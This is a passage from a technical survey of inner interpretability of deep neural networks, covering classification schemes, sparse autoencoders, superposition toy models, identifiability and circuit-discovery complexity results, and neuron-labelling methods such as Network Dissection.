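# Inner interpretability of deep neural networks: its methods by network component and timing, and its links to robustness and continual learning

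## What inner interpretability is and how its methods are classified

Inner interpretability explains the internal parts of a neural network (its weights, its neurons, the subnetworks they form and the activity of its layers) in terms a person can understand. It is needed because engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but the procedure then adjusts the internal parts to fit the training data, producing a working program that nobody has a description of. Good test scores don't show how the program works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two networks can give the same answers by different computations, one of them robust and the other a shortcut that fails on new data.

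Researchers were studying the insides of neural networks long before this work had a name. Barez and colleagues' history goes back to Geoffrey Hinton, who showed in 1986 that the neurons of a small network can come to encode understandable properties of the things it learns about. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised what the layers of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, had learned, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones.

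### The parts of a network

Take a small image classifier. It receives a greyscale photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, which is to say 1,024 numbers, and has to tell cats, dogs and cars apart. Between input and output it has two layers of 50 neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant of its own, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

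a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The number a is the neuron's activation for that photograph. Each of the three output neurons combines the second layer's activations into a score for one class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The network has 53,850 weights (1,024 × 50, plus 50 × 50, plus 50 × 3). These weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with each photograph.

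One layer's 50 activations for one photograph form a vector, or a point in 50-dimensional space. This vector is the layer's latent representation of the photograph. A subnetwork is any selection of neurons and the weights between them. A circuit is a subnetwork that carries out an identifiable task. For example, a circuit might consist of a few first-layer neurons that respond to arcs and a second-layer neuron that combines arcs into wheels.

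A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "has wheels", and researchers often assume that it corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, such as cats and cars. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which causes interference because reading one feature also picks up some of another. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but finding such neurons does not prove superposition, since they can also arise when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

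Most recent work concerns language models, which have the same kinds of parts in a larger arrangement. Nearly all are transformers. A transformer splits text into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each of its layers contains a block of ordinary neurons and a set of attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's.

### What inner methods leave out

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises an AI system's computations in terms humans can understand. It calls a method inner if it explains internal structures and representations, rather than the data, the inputs, the outputs or the model as a whole.

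Inner interpretability excludes input attribution, which identifies the pixels that pushed a classifier towards "car", and black-box testing, which records the classifier's answers to chosen photographs without examining its internals. Räuker and his co-authors also leave aside adversarial techniques, hybrids of networks with symbolic rules, and older rule-based AI. They do not regard any of these as less valuable. They chose inner methods because interest in them was high and because they are well suited to guiding manual changes to a network, reverse engineering it, and finding knowledge that its outputs do not reveal.

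Whether a method counts as inner interpretability depends on what it explains, not on the technique it uses. For example, a gradient measures how fast an output changes as some earlier number changes. Computing a gradient is input attribution if the earlier number is a pixel value, but an inner method if it is the activation of a hidden neuron.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that, on philosophical accounts of mechanistic explanation, the contrast between inner and behavioural approaches is at best misleading, because nobody can form a plausible hypothesis about a mechanism without data on behaviour. This seems right as an account of how researchers work, since someone who switches off a neuron has to look at the outputs to see what changed. But it is only a limited problem for the definition, because the neuron is still what the researcher set out to explain.

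### The grid of components and timing

Räuker and colleagues reviewed over 300 works and sorted them first by network component and then by timing. Intrinsic methods are used during training to make the network easier to interpret, while post hoc methods are used after training. The survey also lists hazards, which are properties of networks that lead to wrong interpretations. Its 21 headings cover ten kinds of post hoc method, seven kinds of intrinsic method, one kind that is both, and three hazards. The table below gives one or two methods for each cell.

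| Component | Intrinsic | Post hoc | Hazards under their own heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Continual learning in which weights specialise by task | Weight masking | Frivolous weights |
| Neurons | Continual learning that adds neurons for new tasks | Searching a dataset for inputs that excite a neuron; ablation | Polysemantic neurons; frivolous neurons |
| Subnetworks | Sparsity; modularity | Partitioning into modules; circuit analysis | None |
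| Latent representations | Disentanglement; adversarial training | Concept vectors; probing | None |

Frivolous weights and neurons are ones that a network can lose with little or no effect on its performance, so explaining one may reveal little about the network. The two rows with no hazards listed have similar problems. Räuker and his co-authors mention that many attention heads are just as dispensable, and they treat entanglement, in which a layer's neurons don't line up with separate concepts, as polysemanticity at the level of a layer.

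For the weights row, a researcher can find the weights in the small classifier that matter for dogs by training a mask, which is a set of on/off switches for all 53,850 weights. The mask is trained to turn off as many weights as possible while the network still tells dogs from everything else. The weights left on form the part that specialises in dogs. For the neuron row, a researcher who suspects that a neuron detects dogs can ablate it by fixing its activation at zero, then check whether accuracy falls on dogs but not on cats and cars.

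A well-known example of a subnetwork is a group of neurons that detects curves in a real image network. In 2020 Nick Cammarata and colleagues worked out how the group does this, then tested their account by replacing parts of the detector with simple, hand-built substitutes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites this check as a model of validation. In the last row, a researcher could label the photographs as taken by day or by night, record the 50 second-layer activations for each, and train a small model, called a probe, to predict the label from them. If the probe succeeds, the representation carries the information, but the classifier may not use it.

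Räuker et al. classify methods by component before timing because how a technique operates on a network typically matters more to an engineer with a goal than when it does so. For example, an engineer repairing a classifier that calls every dog on a road a car needs something to change. A mask identifies weights, ablation identifies a neuron, and a concept vector identifies a direction in activation space. They accept that this ordering separates closely related methods. Continual learning appears in two rows, and many subnetwork methods are weight or neuron methods applied to a group.

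This is a good reason for people who train their own networks. But someone who downloads a finished model has no use for intrinsic methods, so for them the division by timing comes first. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of alignment research, mainly divides methods into intrinsic and post hoc, partly because this division also fits AI systems that aren't neural networks and so have no neurons to sort by.

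### Cases that strain the grid

Continual learning means training a network on one task after another without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of performance on an earlier task when the network learns a new one. Adversarial training means training a network on inputs deliberately perturbed to cause errors, so that it becomes harder to fool. Researchers developed both methods for purposes other than interpretation, but both count as intrinsic under Räuker and colleagues' definition. A technique qualifies if it trains a model to be easier to study or if the resulting model "come[s] with natural interpretations".

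Continual learning methods fall under the second branch. If a weight changes a lot while the network learns one task but little while it learns another, researchers can describe the weight by the task it serves. The survey acknowledges that work on these methods had not yet paid much attention to interpretation. Such descriptions are also limited, because knowing that a weight serves a task involving dogs doesn't tell a researcher what the weight computes.

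Adversarial training is classed as an intrinsic interpretability method because, in experiments, classifiers trained this way did better on several properties related to interpretability, including the quality of images synthesised to excite a chosen neuron. The classification may therefore not hold for some kinds of network. The classification of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is also uncertain. Räuker et al. list it as a partial example of disentanglement because it stops neurons from depending too closely on one another, though it also adds redundancy. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, report a hypothesis that this redundancy is a cause of polysemantic neurons. If so, dropout could also make networks harder to interpret.

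Attention falls under both timings. For each sentence, every attention head in a transformer computes a table of numbers that determine how much each token draws on each of the others. Some models are designed to make this attention interpretable. The ConceptTransformer, for example, directs attention over user-defined concepts, and its attention map serves as the explanation of its output. More often, researchers examine the tables of a model trained without interpretability in mind, which is post hoc analysis. Neither approach guarantees faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes.

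A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, raises a different difficulty, because it is itself a network that somebody has to train. It takes a latent representation h and computes a much longer list of numbers f, from which it rebuilds h:

f = max(0, Eh + b), ĥ = Df + c

Training adjusts E, D, b and c so that ĥ comes close to h while nearly all the entries of f stay at zero. The columns of D then form a dictionary of directions, a few of which account for any one activation vector. Researchers hope that each direction is a feature. The method is post hoc because this training happens after the network under study has been trained and does not change that network's weights. Timing in the grid is relative to the network being explained. The 2022 survey had already put masks and probes in the post hoc column, although they need training too.

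An SAE can also be part of an intrinsic method. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes CoCoMix, which uses an SAE while pretraining a language model. The model learns to predict concept vectors alongside the next token, and CoCoMix inserts the predicted vectors among the model's hidden states, where they affect what comes next. Some researchers instead fine-tune a finished model to make it more readable, which costs less than training a new one. These methods are harder to classify, but are best considered intrinsic to the fine-tuned network.

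### Other ways of dividing the field

Bereska and Gavves place each method on four scales. Causal nature separates methods that only observe from methods that intervene. Phase is the familiar split between intrinsic and post hoc. Locality runs from a single neuron to the whole model, and comprehensiveness from partial insight to a full account of behaviour. There is no scale for network component, though locality covers part of it. The causal scale is the main improvement over the 2022 grid. That grid puts searching a dataset for photographs that excite a neuron in the same cell as switching that neuron off (ablation), although only ablation tests whether the neuron has any effect.

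Sharkey and colleagues divide the field by where the research starts. In reverse engineering, researchers start with the network, break it into parts, propose a role for each part, and test the proposals. In concept-based work, they start with an idea they already have, such as "deception", and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it. The standard tool for this is a probe.

They also dispute the rows of the grid, because they think networks do not divide naturally into the units of their architecture. Neurons and attention heads are often polysemantic. Some representations appear to spread across several layers, while experiments that edit or replace one layer at a time suggest that a layer is too coarse a unit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* raises the same objection to treating neurons, parameters and heads as the natural units. If this is right, methods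 that explain neurons one by one study the wrong units.

The argument is evidence against treating neurons and weights as units of meaning. The 2022 survey already partly reflected this by listing polysemantic neurons as a hazard and including concept vectors in the row for representations. Neurons and weights still belong in the grid as places to intervene, since an engineer can alter a network's computation only through its weights or its activations. Features that extend over several layers are harder to accommodate. Crosscoders, which are relatives of the SAE, can reconstruct the activations of many layers at once, so they don't quite fit in a row for the latent representation of a single layer. Sharkey and colleagues have no settled alternative. They call the correct decomposition of a network an open problem and acknowledge that the field lacks a satisfactory formal definition of a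 feature.

Gao and colleagues, in a survey published at the ACL conference on language processing in July 2026, also use the terms intrinsic and post hoc but define them differently. They call a method intrinsic if its interpretable components are part of the model's computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. An SAE is usually not intrinsic in this sense, because it is separate from the model and only approximates it. This approximation can make the model perform much worse. When researchers at OpenAI ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries, its language modelling fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

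Taken alone, the test lets in too much. A dog neuron that happened to form in an ordinary classifier also lies on the path of the computation, and nobody designed it. The survey needs its further condition, that transparency be built into the architecture and the training process, to keep such accidents out. It then sorts the intrinsic methods by five design principles:

- functional transparency, where the formula itself is readable, as in an additive model F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) that gives each input its own separate curve;
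- concept alignment, where the prediction has to pass through concepts that people have named;
- representational decomposability, where separate factors of meaning get separate parts of the latent space;
- explicit modularisation, where a router sends each input to a few specialised modules;
- latent sparsity induction, where training pushes an ordinary architecture towards few active connections or neurons.

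Adversarial training and continual learning are not among the five. A survey that groups methods by what they were designed to do has no obvious place for methods that make a network more interpretable as a side effect. These are the methods that link interpretability to robustness and forgetting, and the 2022 definition includes them.

Barez and colleagues classify methods by the evidence they provide. They distinguish behavioural, input attribution, concept-based and mechanistic methods, and they require mechanistic analysis both to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. A probe by itself meets only the first requirement. If a researcher then pushes activations along the direction that the probe found, and behaviour changes as predicted, the work becomes mechanistic. Classifying methods by how researchers use them makes them harder to catalogue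 but is probably more accurate. This scheme also makes mechanistic interpretability narrower than inner interpretability, which includes purely observational work.

The SAE lands in a different place under each scheme:

| Classification | Main division | Where a standard SAE falls |
|---|---|---|
| Räuker and colleagues | Component, then timing | Latent representations, post hoc (by extension, since it has no heading in the survey) |
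| Bereska and Gavves | Causal nature, phase, locality, comprehensiveness | Observational, post hoc, both local and global, comprehensive |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Reverse engineering or concept-based | The decomposition step of reverse engineering |
| Gao and colleagues | On or off the path of the computation | Post hoc |
| Barez and colleagues | Kind of evidence | Mechanistic |

The entries in the second and last rows are in tension. An SAE is observational if a researcher only inspects it, but it counts as mechanistic once someone intervenes on the features it has found.

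### Kinds of evidence and what each can support

Two studies in the same category of any of these schemes can support claims of very different strength, so it helps to specify which claims each kind of evidence can support.

A mathematical proof applies to every network that meets its conditions, but it does not establish whether a particular trained network meets them. One such proof shows that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

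Observation establishes correlation, for example that a neuron is active when there are dogs in the picture. Even a pattern that looks clear can mislead. Sharkey and colleagues describe how people examining single directions in the language model BERT gave them very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. An observed pattern is therefore a hypothesis about what a part of the network does, and it holds at most for the kind of data the researcher examined.

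Researchers can intervene on a trained network to show that a part affects the output, but the comparison they choose limits what they can conclude. Suppose they take activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and insert them into a run on "the capital of France is", and the answer changes from Paris to Rome. This locates a difference between the runs that affects the answer, but it doesn't show how the model comes to output a city name at all, because it does so in both runs. Other pathways may also contribute to the same behaviour. Barez and colleagues therefore argue that changing a behaviour through intervention is a much weaker result than identifying its mechanism.

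Training experiments compare networks trained in different ways, for example with and without adversarial examples. Unlike studies of a single finished network, they can show that a training method makes networks more readable. The conclusion depends on how readability is measured. Most studies use a proxy such as sparsity or modularity, and Gao and colleagues warn that these proxies do not reliably track what people find interpretable.

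Researchers can test an interpretability method by compiling a simple program into a network's weights, or planting a flaw in a network, and checking whether the method recovers what they put there. This is the cleanest check on a method because the correct explanation is known in advance. However, a method that correctly explains a hand-made network may still fail on one whose structure came from training.

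Testing an explanation in practice means checking whether it helps somebody find a fault, edit a model or monitor one. The highest standard Sharkey and colleagues set for this is a fair comparison with the best alternative methods on real tasks that were not chosen to favor the tool. In early 2025 they found such comparisons still uncommon. Outperforming the alternatives is strong evidence that a tool is useful but weaker evidence that the explanation is true, since an edit can work for reasons other than those the explanation gives.

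## Mathematical results on what can be recovered from a network

Reverse engineering a network makes sense only if the evidence fits only one account of how the network works and finding that account is computationally feasible. Several mathematical results bear on these conditions. Most concern networks far simpler than a language model, and this simplicity makes exact answers possible.

### Features that share dimensions

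Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network in which superposition occurs. Its input x is a list of n features, each a number from 0 to 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stands for feature i in the hidden layer, and Wᵀ reads each feature back by measuring how far h points along its direction. Putting the first equation into the second gives, for feature i,

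x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The sum in the middle is the interference. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but at most m directions can be. Training minimises the weighted squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Five features can be represented in two dimensions by five arrows of length 1 pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart and have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309. The other pairs are 144° apart and have a dot product of −0.809. If only feature 1 is present, at full strength, then Wᵀh = (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309). ReLU removes the negative values, but the outputs for features 2 and 5 are still 0.309 when they should be 0. A bias of −0.309 removes these unwanted outputs but also reduces the correct one to 0.691. Overall, the squared error falls from 0.191 to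 0.095. Longer arrows (squared length 1.447, with a bias of −0.447) would bring the correct output back to 1, but weaker signals would still come out too low, and any below 0.309 would disappear.

Errors can appear when several features are present together. The network recovers features 1 and 2 exactly, because each raises the other's output by the amount the bias subtracts. With features 1 and 3, it outputs zero for both and 0.309 for feature 2, which is absent. No choice of bias would fix this, because W₁ + W₃ equals 0.618W₂. The hidden layer h is therefore in the same state as if feature 2 alone were present at strength 0.618, and no method could tell from h which of the two inputs produced it.

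The table compares the pentagon with a simpler code that gives two features a dimension each and drops the other three. The errors are squared errors averaged over all combinations of features, assuming that the features are equally important and that each is either absent or at full strength.

| Features present | Pentagon | Two dedicated dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
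| 3 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 3.00 |

The pentagon has a lower average error than the dedicated code only when inputs are sparse, so that few features occur together. If each feature is present a tenth of the time, independently of the others, the pentagon's average error is 0.12 and the dedicated code's is 0.27, even if the dedicated code uses its biases to output the average value of the features it drops. If each feature is present half the time, the pentagon's average error is 1.47 and the dedicated code's is 0.75.

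Trained networks behaved in much the same way. Elhage and colleagues gave the five features different importances and found that, with dense inputs, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five in the pentagon. These arrangements depend on the ReLU. In a purely linear network, negative overlaps do as much damage as positive ones, so representing more features than there are dimensions never helps. Two dimensions also leave unusually little room for extra features, whereas in high-dimensional spaces the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

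For two features in one dimension, the researchers could calculate the exact loss from keeping one feature, keeping the other, or storing both in opposite directions. The best option switches abruptly as sparsity and relative importance change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the resulting phase diagram as a conceptual map, not a theorem about every layer of every model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the case of equally important features. It distinguishes partial representation, where features overlap and the network still leaves some out, from full representation, where the network keeps them all.

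The toy model depends on strong assumptions. Its creators chose the features, made them independent and sparse, and trained the network only to reproduce them. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) investigated this by measuring superposition in trained networks. It used a sparse autoencoder to estimate how many features a layer effectively uses, then divided that by the layer's number of neurons. In toy models, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value. In small transformers that carry out algorithmic tasks, the ratio was at most 1, showing no sign of superposition, probably because the inputs weren't sparse. Dropout reduced the ratio, although it is suspected of creating polysemantic neurons. Both could be true, since redundancy can spread a feature over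 many neurons without increasing the number of features. The measure is limited by the quality of the autoencoder's features, but the results suggest that superposition depends on the task.

### Recovering the factors behind the data

The experimenter knows the features in the toy model but has to discover them in real data. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that unlabelled data alone is not enough to identify them. In their setting, a few independently drawn factors z, such as the lighting and the position of an object, generate an observation x, such as a photograph. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one part of it.

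The theorem assumes at least two independent factors, with density p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z almost everywhere.

The idea is easiest to see with two factors that each follow the standard bell curve. Rotate them by 45°:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

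The new quantities, u₁ and u₂, are also independent and follow the standard bell curve, but changing the lighting z₁ changes both. A second world could have u₁ and u₂ as its real factors and a camera that undoes the rotation before taking the picture. It would produce the same photographs equally often, so no number of photographs can show which world they came from. A representation that separates the factors of one world mixes those of the other.

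A plain rotation can change other distributions. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, and rotating them tilts the square. The proof avoids this by stretching each factor separately until it follows a bell curve, rotating, and then reversing the stretching. The resulting points fill the original square evenly, but each coordinate now mixes both factors.

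The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, but real data have structure, and a learning method can recover the underlying factors if its biases match that structure. For example, independent component analysis can recover independent, non-Gaussian factors from linear mixtures of them. Supervision also helps, either through labels for a few examples or through known relations between samples, such as successive frames of a video. The proof covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expected the result to extend to dependent ones.

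Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, summarise evidence that the theorem about arbitrary data matters in practice. They trained over 12,000 models on seven datasets and found no way to tell good training runs from bad ones without labels. The choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variance in the scores, and settings and random seeds mattered more.

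The theorem is about learning from data, but someone who studies a trained network also has its weights, which remove only some of the ambiguity. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you multiply a word embedding (the vector that stands for a word) by an invertible matrix M and build M⁻¹ into the weights that follow, the embedding's coordinates change but the model's outputs stay the same. The individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning. An activation function such as ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. This gives a reason to look at individual neurons, but it does not guarantee that features align with them.

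### The cost of searching for circuits

Finding a circuit means choosing among subsets of neurons. The small image classifier described earlier has 100 hidden neurons, which form about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, far too many to test one by one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a better search method could avoid testing them all. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks of plain layers like that classifier, and restated researchers' questions about circuits as precisely defined computational problems.

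A network with four hidden neurons is enough to show what these questions mean. It has two on/off inputs and has to answer yes when exactly one is on:

a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), a₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), a₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), a₄ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network's answer is yes if the score a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − 2a₄ exceeds 0.5. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that still gives the network's answer when all other neurons are set to zero. The pairs {a₁, a₂} and {a₃, a₄} are both sufficient circuits, and both are minimal because neither neuron in a pair is sufficient alone. They are also global circuits, which means they are correct on every possible input, while a local circuit only has to be correct on the inputs under study. For example, a₂ alone is a local circuit for the input (0, 1), but it fails on (1, 0).

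| Question | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Do k or fewer neurons form a sufficient circuit? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does ablating k or fewer neurons, or clamping them to a set value, change the answer? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does copying the activations of k or fewer neurons from one run into others carry its answer over? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do k or fewer neurons include at least one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
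| Does the answer survive the loss of any k neurons from a chosen set? | coNP-complete, but feasible for a small set | coNP-hard, but feasible for a small set and few inputs |
| Which neurons respond to one group of inputs and not to another? | Fast | Open |
| Which sufficient circuit has at least one known breaking point? | Fast | Open |

No algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard or coNP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A computer can still check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem quickly. It cannot do so in the global search for a sufficient circuit, which is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because checking a candidate circuit means comparing it with the network on all inputs.

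Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out five standard kinds of approximation for the first four questions in the table. These include finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, and using a method that is right with high probability. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow.

A quasi-minimal circuit, described in the last row, is easier to find. It suffices and contains at least one neuron whose removal is known to break it, but it may also contain neurons that do nothing. One way to find such a circuit is to delete neurons one after another until the answer changes, then put the last one back. On the input (0, 1), deleting a₁ and then a₂ from the four-neuron network leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting a₃ as well changes it. The resulting circuit consists of a₃ and a₄, although a₄ contributes nothing for that input. The procedure needs at most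 one test per neuron. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a well-known automated method for finding circuits, which also removes one part at a time, is suited to this easier problem. That would explain why its circuits can be informative and still contain unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs.

Another way to approach the NP-complete questions is to translate them into the satisfiability problem of logic, which can be done efficiently. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, but existing solvers handle it reasonably well in practice, so a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable in ordinary cases. A worst-case result means that every fast algorithm fails on some network, possibly one that training would never produce. The proofs also require the circuit to give the network's exact answer, and they don't establish how hard the search is when a close answer is enough.

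Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but think the evidence so far is against this, partly because existing methods find different circuits. This disagreement seems to be weaker evidence than they suggest, because methods may also disagree when a network contains several equally good circuits.

### Several explanations of one network

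According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that a behaviour need not have a unique explanation under mechanistic interpretability's own criteria. In small networks, several circuits or algorithms could explain the same behaviour equally well.

An explanation of this kind identifies an algorithm and where in the network it runs, and either part can be ambiguous. In the four-neuron network, 6 of the 16 possible subsets of hidden neurons are sufficient for all inputs. The two minimal sufficient subsets share no neurons and suggest different algorithms. Neurons a₁ and a₂ check whether one input is on while the other is off, with one neuron for each case. Neurons a₃ and a₄ count the inputs that are on and cancel the count if it reaches two. The algorithm is ambiguous even within the first subset, because a₁ and a₂ are never active together, so "either is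 active" and "exactly one is active" describe the final step equally well.

This proves that explanations can fail to be unique, but not that they usually do. Larger models show signs of the problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples that define a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and that one method for transformers gave markedly different circuits when researchers only paraphrased the prompts. This instability may arise because the method had too few examples, which more data would fix, or because several explanations fit the network's behaviour, in which case the ambiguity would remain with any amount of data.

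*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many failures in the field share a root cause in non-identifiability, the lack of a uniquely determined answer. It proposes that methods present the whole set of explanations that fit, instead of an arbitrary one, and show which changes to the question would shrink that set. In the four-neuron network, for example, the score is 2 whenever the answer is yes, but each minimal circuit gives only 1. If an explanation must match the score as well as the answer, both circuits fail and only the full set of four neurons passes, so the explanation is unique but no smaller than the network.

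Whether this ambiguity is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for. Either minimal circuit predicts the network's answers perfectly, so someone who only needs predictions can use whichever is easier to understand. An engineer who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about both, because removing a₁ and a₂ changes no answers. Ambiguity is also a problem when a company submits a circuit to a regulator as evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* examines this case by varying seven defensible choices in the analysis and tracing their effects on the regulatory statement. It concludes that circuit-level evidence is not robust to this variation. A company could therefore choose, even unintentionally, the analysis that supports the claim it wants to make.

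## Observing what individual neurons respond to

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a dataset through the network, rank the inputs by the neuron's activation, and look for what the top ones share. Researchers call these inputs dataset examples. If the 20 photographs that most strongly activate a neuron in the small classifier all contain dogs, a reasonable first guess is that the neuron responds to dogs.

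The guess could easily be wrong, because the top 20 of 10,000 photographs are only the most extreme 0.2% of the data. The neuron could also respond at half strength to hundreds of cars, and someone who looked only at the top 20 would miss them. Räuker and colleagues point out that methods of this kind also depend on how varied the dataset is. A neuron that responds to both foxes and dogs will look like a dog neuron if the dataset has no foxes.

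### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the researcher's eye with a calculation. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. A neuron in such a network produces a map of activations, with high values where it finds its pattern. The method compares this map with labels that people have given to regions of the picture:

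1. Collect labelled concepts. Bau and colleagues merged several datasets into one, called Broden, which covers objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of its labels apply to individual pixels.
2. Record the neuron's activation at every position in every image, and set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of these values exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
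4. Compare the marked region M with the region L of each of 1,197 concepts, using intersection over union: IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.
5. Give the neuron the label of the best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels, the concept "dog" covers 80, and the two regions share 60. Together they cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. The real calculation adds up pixels over the whole dataset.

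The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. In the same example, seven shared pixels would pass it. However, the activation threshold keeps scores low even for good detectors. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and the neuron's region covers 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even when the neuron is active only inside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not how networks rank.

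Crowdworkers also checked the labels from Network Dissection. They saw 15 images with a neuron's most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The network was a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In its last convolutional layer, the raters agreed with earlier human-written labels for 194 of 256 neurons. For these neurons, they accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection, while a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, these figures fell to 37% and 82%, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early neurons detect.

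A neuron's label means little if random mixtures of neurons can be labelled just as easily, and earlier work had found no difference between individual neurons and such mixtures. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation Q to all 256 neurons of the last convolutional layer and running the labelling procedure on the new axes. For example, a 45° rotation replaces a dog neuron a₁ and a car neuron a₂ with (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₁ − a₂)/√2, and the first responds to both dogs and cars. The random rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less.

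The rotation loses no information, so the next step of the network can undo it and leave every output unchanged, as with the word embeddings described earlier. A network can therefore perform equally well whether or not its individual neurons are readable.

This is good evidence that the neurons in that layer are special directions, which fits the earlier point that ReLU treats each neuron separately. But the test compared them only with random directions, so another set, such as the dictionary of an SAE, could still be easier to interpret than the neurons.

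### From single words to formulas

A one-word label for a neuron is often too narrow. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) describe a neuron that Network Dissection had labelled "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. They combined concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and a formula of ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17. The formula included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, so the neuron seems to detect sports grounds in general.

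Beam search built the formulas by keeping the ten best found so far, extending each by one concept, and keeping the ten best again. Across the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, formulas of up to ten concepts raised the mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. This is a clear improvement, but most of the neurons' behaviour remains unexplained.

Mu and Andreas also studied a language network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One neuron made the network more likely to answer "contradiction" when the first sentence contained the word "man" and the second did not. The better a formula fitted a neuron in this network, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60, compared with 0.31 in the scene classifier). This is likely because simple word rules are poor guides to whether sentences contradict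 each other, so a neuron that follows one closely is probably a flawed shortcut, even though it is easy to interpret.

Beam search can discard the beginning of the best formula before completing it. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed an algorithm that rules out large groups of formulas at once and always finds the best one. They found that 10–40% of earlier beam-search explanations were suboptimal when concepts overlapped. Even the best formula can only use the concepts in the dataset. Mu and Andreas found a neuron that matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but it detects vertical rails, which the dataset doesn't label.

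### Descriptions written by language models

Describing neurons in free text avoids the need for a fixed list of concepts. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarises their procedure. GPT-4 reads five 64-token excerpts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a description. Given only that description and some new text, it then predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.33%, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more.

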